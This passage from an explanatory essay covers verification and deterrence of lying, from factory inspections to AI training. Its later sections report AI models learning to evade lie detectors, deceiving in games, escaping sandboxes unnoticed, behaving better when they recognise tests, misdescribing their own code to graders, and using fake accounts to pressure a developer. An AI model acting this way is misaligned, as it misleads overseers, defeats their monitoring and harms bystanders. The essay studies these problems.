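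1. The factory seals each monthly figure by publishing a code that hides the number but prevents the factory from changing it later. Anyone can combine the twelve codes into a code for their total without opening them.
2. If the total is 900 tonnes, the factory is 100 tonnes below the limit. It writes this gap as a ten-digit binary number and seals each digit.
3. It proves that the total and the gap add up to 1,000, and that each sealed digit is 0 or 1. To test each digit, the regulator sends random challenges. The factory can answer them reliably only if the digit is 0 or 1, and its answers look the same in both cases.

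If the total were 1,050 tonnes, the gap would be −50, which ten binary digits cannot represent. The regulator therefore learns that the total is within the limit, but not the exact figure.

The proof covers only the sealed figures, which may not match the actual pollution in the air. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading just below the legal limit could have produced a cryptographically valid proof that the reading was below the limit. The technique prevents lies about what the records contain, so a dishonest factory has to falsify the records.

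A tamper-resistant meter that signs each reading would make false reporting harder, because the factory could not substitute its own numbers. But the signature shows only which device took the reading. When officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air samplers, the samplers measured filtered air, and signing the readings would not have revealed this. The regulator still needs to inspect the meter or compare its readings with an independent source.

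### Keeping the timing and content of checks secret

If an agent knows when an inspection will happen, the inspector may see only what the agent has prepared. Suppose a factory saves 1 for each day it turns off its filters, and an inspector who finds them off imposes a fine of 40. The inspector can make only one visit in a 30-day month. If the factory knows the date, it runs the filters that day and saves 29 over the rest of the month. If every day is equally likely, the expected fine for turning them off on the first day is 40/30, or 1.33, which is more than the 1 it would save, so it leaves them on.

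If the inspector visits exactly once a month, even on a random date, the factory can safely turn off its filters after the visit for the rest of the month, which is 14.5 days on average. A separate draw each morning, with a one-in-thirty chance of a visit, keeps the risk the same every day. The drawback is that 36 percent of months will have no visit, while others will have several.

It helps to keep the date of each inspection secret while disclosing how often inspections happen. A factory that doesn't know inspections are frequent has no reason to behave as if they were. In the earlier inspection game, a buyer who could credibly announce how often it would inspect did much better than one who could not.

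Secrecy also makes it harder to hold inspectors to account. An inspector might skip visits, target a rival's factory or sell the inspection dates. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that cryptography may help with commitment problems, and a digital seal can help here. The inspector draws the dates at random in front of a trusted witness, publishes a sealed list and opens it at the end of the year so that everyone can check whether the visits took place as planned. The inspector could still tip off a factory, but drawing each date on the morning of the visit leaves little time to do so.

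**Secret test questions** apply the same principle to reports. Suppose an organiser asks people to classify 100 photographs as showing damaged or undamaged buildings, and already knows the right answer for ten of them. A careful rater makes a mistake on 2 percent of the photographs, while someone who guesses is wrong half the time. The organiser withholds payment from anyone who gets at least two of the ten wrong:

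| What the rater does | Chance of losing payment |
|---|---|
| Examines every photograph | 1.6% |
| Guesses on a random fifth | 33% |
| Guesses on all of them | 99% |
| Recognises the ten tests and guesses on the rest | 1.6% |

The test catches most people who invent all their answers but only a third of those who invent a few, so modest cheating may still be profitable. Someone who knows which photographs are tests can cheat on all the others without increasing the risk of getting caught.

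The tests become harder to keep secret the more they are used. Raters who can talk privately may notice that the same photographs keep appearing, and tests that look unusually clear stand out even to a rater working alone. The organiser can draw test photographs at random from the ordinary ones and replace them often, but then someone trustworthy has to establish the right answer for each new one.

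## AI agents trained and deployed where lies may be detected

The raters and factory owners discussed so far choose what to report knowing that someone may check. An AI system can become more honest, or better at lying, without making any such choice. During training, an algorithm scores the system's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring penalises certain lies, the system tells fewer of them, even if it never reasons about getting caught.

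An agent can be deterred by penalties it expects, but training shapes its behavior through the penalties it actually receives. If the checker misses a lie during training, the agent may even be rewarded for it, and raising the penalty for the lies the checker catches does not change that. After training, announcing a new penalty affects the agent's answers only if the agent takes it into account.

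OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. In some cases it then avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway.

### A lie detector that decides which answers experts review

Developers often train language models on the preferences of reviewers, who compare two answers and pick the better one. If a reviewer likes a false answer and cannot tell that it is false, training rewards the lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a possible remedy for cases where reliable reviewers are too expensive to check everything:

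1. Expensive reviewers label a small share of the answers, usually 5 percent, as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer uses these labels to train a lie detector, which reads the model's internal activity instead of only its words.
3. Cheap reviewers judge the remaining answers, but an expensive reviewer examines any answer the detector flags.
4. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences.

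The experiment used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave generated with other language models. Each example contains background information for the assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it, so the experiment does not cover misleading truths or silence.

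A fixed rule stood in for the reviewers. It assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie, then selected between two answers at random, with odds set by their rewards. It selected an undetected lie over a truthful answer 73 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, it would select a detected lie over a truthful answer 12 percent of the time, although the paper reports 5 percent.

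If the detector catches a share *q* of lies, the average lie earns 2 − 3*q*, which is less than the reward for the truth when *q* is above one-third. A model trained with a detector that catches 57 percent of lies still lied in 93 percent of its answers, even though that detector meets the earlier deterrence condition.

The average reward for lying is misleading because some lies are easier to detect than others. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of one kind of lie and none of another, and both are equally common in the data. The average lie then earns 0.65, less than the truth, but a lie of the second kind always earns 2. An agent that discovers the second kind during training will learn to favour it, however severe the penalty for the first.

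### When training produced honesty and when it produced undetected lies

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and compared two training methods. In the first, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question. A second model, trained to predict the reviewers' preferences, scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In the second, DPO, the model learns directly from the existing pairs of answers, without generating its own.

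GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the trained models' answers to new questions, and agreed with human judgments 91 percent of the time. Three of the trained models gave these results on the same 100 questions:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the deception rate jumped to more than 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. The trained models then almost always evaded the detector used in labelling. Under DPO, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Before this training, the rate was 22 percent, partly because some background information told the assistant that outsiders were forcing it to lie.

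Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets a model try several answers to the same question and learn which score well. DPO gives it one fixed pair of answers per question, which may be too little to learn what distinguishes an undetected lie from a detected one.

**Closeness to an honest model.** GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here a version of Llama that had first learned to imitate the preferred answers. The training objective is

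reward − *β* × (distance from the reference model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, deception fell towards zero as *β* increased. When *β* was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, *β* mattered much less. The penalty helps only if the reference model is honest, and this one rarely lied.

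The detector caught about 68 percent of lies when it flagged 0.1 percent of truthful answers, and about 91 percent when it flagged 1 percent. For 60,000 truthful answers, the first setting leads to 60 unnecessary reviews and the second to 600. A developer who wants fewer reviews therefore has a reason to choose the 0.1 percent setting, at which GRPO is more likely to produce a deceptive model.

Reviewing only flagged answers saves the most when lies are rare. If 1 percent of answers are lies, a detector that catches 80 percent of them and flags 1 percent of truthful answers sends 1.8 percent of all answers to expensive reviewers. Reviewing the same number of answers at random would catch only 1.8 percent of the lies. This comparison leaves out the cost of the reviews needed to train the detector, which rises when lies are hard to find.

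Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising every flagged answer without an expensive review. The results were similar at most detection rates, and most answers were honest when the detector caught 80 to 90 percent of lies. Above 90 percent, deception increased again in preliminary tests, possibly because the detector was now flagging many truthful answers. Penalising those answers teaches the model what the detector reacts to, which may help it evade detection.

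The sudden jump in lying under GRPO is not fully explained. In a further experiment, Cundy and Gleave gave the scoring model the true rewards, which made it better at recognising undetected lies. Training then needed a more accurate detector to produce honesty. But when the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, the share of undetected lies that the scoring model recognised rose only from about 35 to 55 percent, while the deception rate jumped from about 25 to 90 percent.

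The detector still scored many of the lies it missed as more suspicious than honest answers. A second check with a lower threshold could therefore have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of training to check whether the model has learned to evade the rest.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the most capable models. The results showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The detector worked better on larger models, including a 70-billion-parameter model used only to test the detector. But a larger scoring model might also learn more quickly which lies go undetected. The experiment used one dataset, simulated reviewers and models that Meta had already trained to be honest.

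### Broken promises between agents

A report is about something already true or false, such as a cost or a past accident, while a promise is about what the speaker will do. Others can often see whether an agent kept its promise, but a broken promise does not prove that the agent lied, because it may have meant what it said and changed its plan later. Showing that it lied requires evidence of what it intended when it made the promise.

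An early experiment with AI agents used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves at the same time, so everyone can see who has broken an agreement. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues found that agents able to agree on joint plans did better than agents that could not communicate. But when agreements were not binding, agents that broke them gained an advantage over agents that relied on them.

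Punishment removed much of the advantage of breaking agreements and encouraged mostly truthful communication. Some agents stopped negotiating with a player that had broken an agreement. Others also tried to damage its position in the game, which worked better. The agents did not need to know what the player had intended, because they punished the broken agreement itself.

Language models can also plan to break a promise before they make it. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, compares three settings. In the first, nine language models announced what they would do in a game played once, and then chose their moves. When they broke a promise, they usually did not mention in their reasoning that they were deceiving anyone.

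In the second setting, models played repeated games in which each round had a private planning stage, a public announcement and a final decision. Most of the deception consisted of false commitments that the models had planned in private, so they still planned to deceive even with a history of past rounds. Repetition may not explain the difference from the first setting, though, because the separate planning stage might have encouraged planning or just made it easier to observe.

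The third setting was a simulation in which agents gathered resources and could write to one another freely. Deception depended more on how scarce resources were than on whether the agents' goals agreed, and it occurred mostly in private messages. Agents that planned to deceive did so by withholding information. A monitor that checks messages for false statements cannot detect this, because the withheld information was never sent.

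Shi found that each of three monitoring methods had its own weakness. In the repeated games, for instance, the models' reported trust in one another poorly predicted what happened in play. In the same thesis, Shi reviewed 50 tests of deception in language models and found that they covered made-up statements much more than omissions. An agent could therefore do well on most existing tests and still deceive others by withholding information.

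### Why honest behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence

After training, developers often use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

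*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, summarises several of the institute's tests. Without writing out its work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may therefore miss more of what a capable model is doing.

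In another test, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure is for a version without its usual safeguards and excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

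According to 凤凰网科技, the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or to lie in 20 percent of its answers when it thinks nobody is testing it. The model then passes 20 tests without telling a lie:

| Tests the model recognises | Chance that a lying model passes all 20 | Chance that this model is a lying one |
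|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 18 of 20 | 64% | 39% |
| All 20 | 100% | 50% |

The table assumes that a lying model never lies in a test it recognises. If the model recognises every test, the developer learns nothing from the results, however many tests there are. The developer faces the same problem as the organiser whose raters can tell which photographs are tests.

Models from several companies can recognise tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so researchers also need to measure its behaviour both when it knows it is being tested and when it does not.

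peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with a task that gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat. A single added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks and found that it cheated about 10 percent of the time, a third as often as the next most honest model. But in some of these cases it had falsely described the numbers in its own code, and at first its account made the grader's accusations look like mistakes. It also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test. The low cheating rate may therefore partly reflect a shift away from obvious cheating. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice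 describes it as very tentative.

Knowledge of a test can also make behaviour look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests at OpenAI with their behaviour in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

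These two experiments do not necessarily conflict. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned what the benchmark measured, so it may have revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The experiments also used different models and tasks. Together they suggest that developers cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave a little worse in real use than in tests.

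In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The aim should be *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

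An AI's bad behaviour is still informative when the AI recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

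The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model that wrongly decides it is in a test can do real damage. Newer models behaved better in the recreated situation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

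### Why AI systems may not believe what people promise them

AI systems can rarely check what people tell them. A developer might want to offer a model something it values in return for revealing its hidden goals or showing its full abilities in a test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, which sets out Lukas Finnveden's proposals, explains why the model might not believe the offer. The developer controls most of what the model sees and remembers, and researchers regularly put models in made-up situations. No law forbids defrauding an AI system, and a user can pretend to speak for the developer.

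Suppose a model would lose something it values at 2 by revealing a hidden goal, and the developer promises something it values at 10 in return. The model gains by accepting only if it thinks the offer is more than 20 percent likely to be genuine. If researchers make nine fake offers for every real one and the model cannot tell them apart, it should refuse them all. Tests have to look real to work well, but this makes it harder for the model to recognize the genuine offers it should accept.

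Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a self-described rough research note, turns Finnveden's proposals into a three-part policy that a company could adopt.

**Honesty tags.** The company chooses a pair of markers and promises not to deceive a model with any statement between them. It trains its models to recognise the markers, removes the markers from users' messages, and lets only a few administrators use them. A compliance officer reviews every use and reports publicly each quarter. Researchers can still run deceptive experiments as long as they leave the markers out.

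The tags work only if the model believes that the company follows the policy. A company could adopt the policy early, so that later models learn about it from public discussion and internal records in their training data. But the company chooses that data and could fake it. A cryptographic signature may not solve this problem, because Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to verify one without outside tools, which the company could also tamper with.

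Publishing the markers would help convince models that the policy is real, but would make it easier for others to misuse them. The policy also has exceptions. Training data may contain false statements between the markers, and the company may use false tagged statements to test some models it has trained not to trust the tags. The policy might also fail when the stakes are highest, because a speaker with a long honest record may then gain most by abusing it once, as in Sobel's model of credibility.

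Finnveden proposes that developers not deceive models about the kinds of deals they may later want to make honestly. Developers could still give models false information about weapons, hide security measures and test whether models would misbehave. They could even tell a model that some of its information on these subjects is false, without saying which, so that it is uncertain rather than deceived.

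The main objection is that this rules out useful experiments. Researchers sometimes make a model a false offer to learn how it responds to offers from its developer. It is also hard to say which experiments resemble a genuine offer too closely. Forethought suggests a compromise in which the company makes sure that its models normally know the honesty policy, and forbids fake offers only when a model doesn't know the policy or is confused about it. However, constant reminders of the policy could distract a model from its work or make it suspect that it is being tested.

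The company would try to compensate a model for any harm it suffers from helping people, especially if someone deceived it. If the model believes this, it can accept an offer without being sure that the offer is genuine. The company would keep copies of its deployed models, and records of experiments in which they were deceived, so that it could compensate them later.

This promise must also be credible, but the draft policy states only a broad intention, not a firm commitment. Nobody yet knows what would count as harm to an AI system or what would make up for it. The company must also find out later what the model did. Finnveden is optimistic about this because he expects future AI systems to be very good at investigating the past.

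### Preferences, copies and penalties

The conditions for truthful mechanisms in earlier sections apply to agents that have fixed preferences and respond to the rules. Training can change an AI system's preferences, if it has any. Penalizing detected lies may train it to avoid all lies or only those that get detected. Cundy and Gleave obtained both outcomes with the same rewards by changing the detector's accuracy or the training method.

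A trained system may not act consistently on its preferences and beliefs. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, a new description of a test's purpose changed the models' behaviour, and Mythos 5 attacked people even though it could identify them as real when asked. A designer who calculates payoffs assuming that a model will act on its stated beliefs may therefore get the wrong answer.

Reputation requires a lasting identity. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each for a single task. A copy that will never trade again loses nothing from a bad record, unless it cares what happens to the other copies or to its owner. The owner can also switch to a different model, as a cheater can return under a new pseudonym. Redwood Research considers deals in which one copy accepts an offer on behalf of the rest, but such deals depend on the copies sharing goals and each believing the deal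 took place. Forethought leaves open whether the relevant individual is the model, one running copy or a system of many copies.

Finally, to deter the agent itself, the penalty has to matter to it. A training algorithm uses negative rewards to change the model, but the finished model will not necessarily dislike similar penalties. If a court fines a deployed agent that has no money of its own, the owner pays. The owner can respond by choosing a different model, checking the agent's statements or asking the developer to train the model differently, so a fine can reduce lying even if the agent is indifferent to it.

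The Diplomacy agents came much closer to meeting the theory's conditions. They pursued a fixed goal, kept the same identity throughout a game, and were less likely to win when other players punished them.
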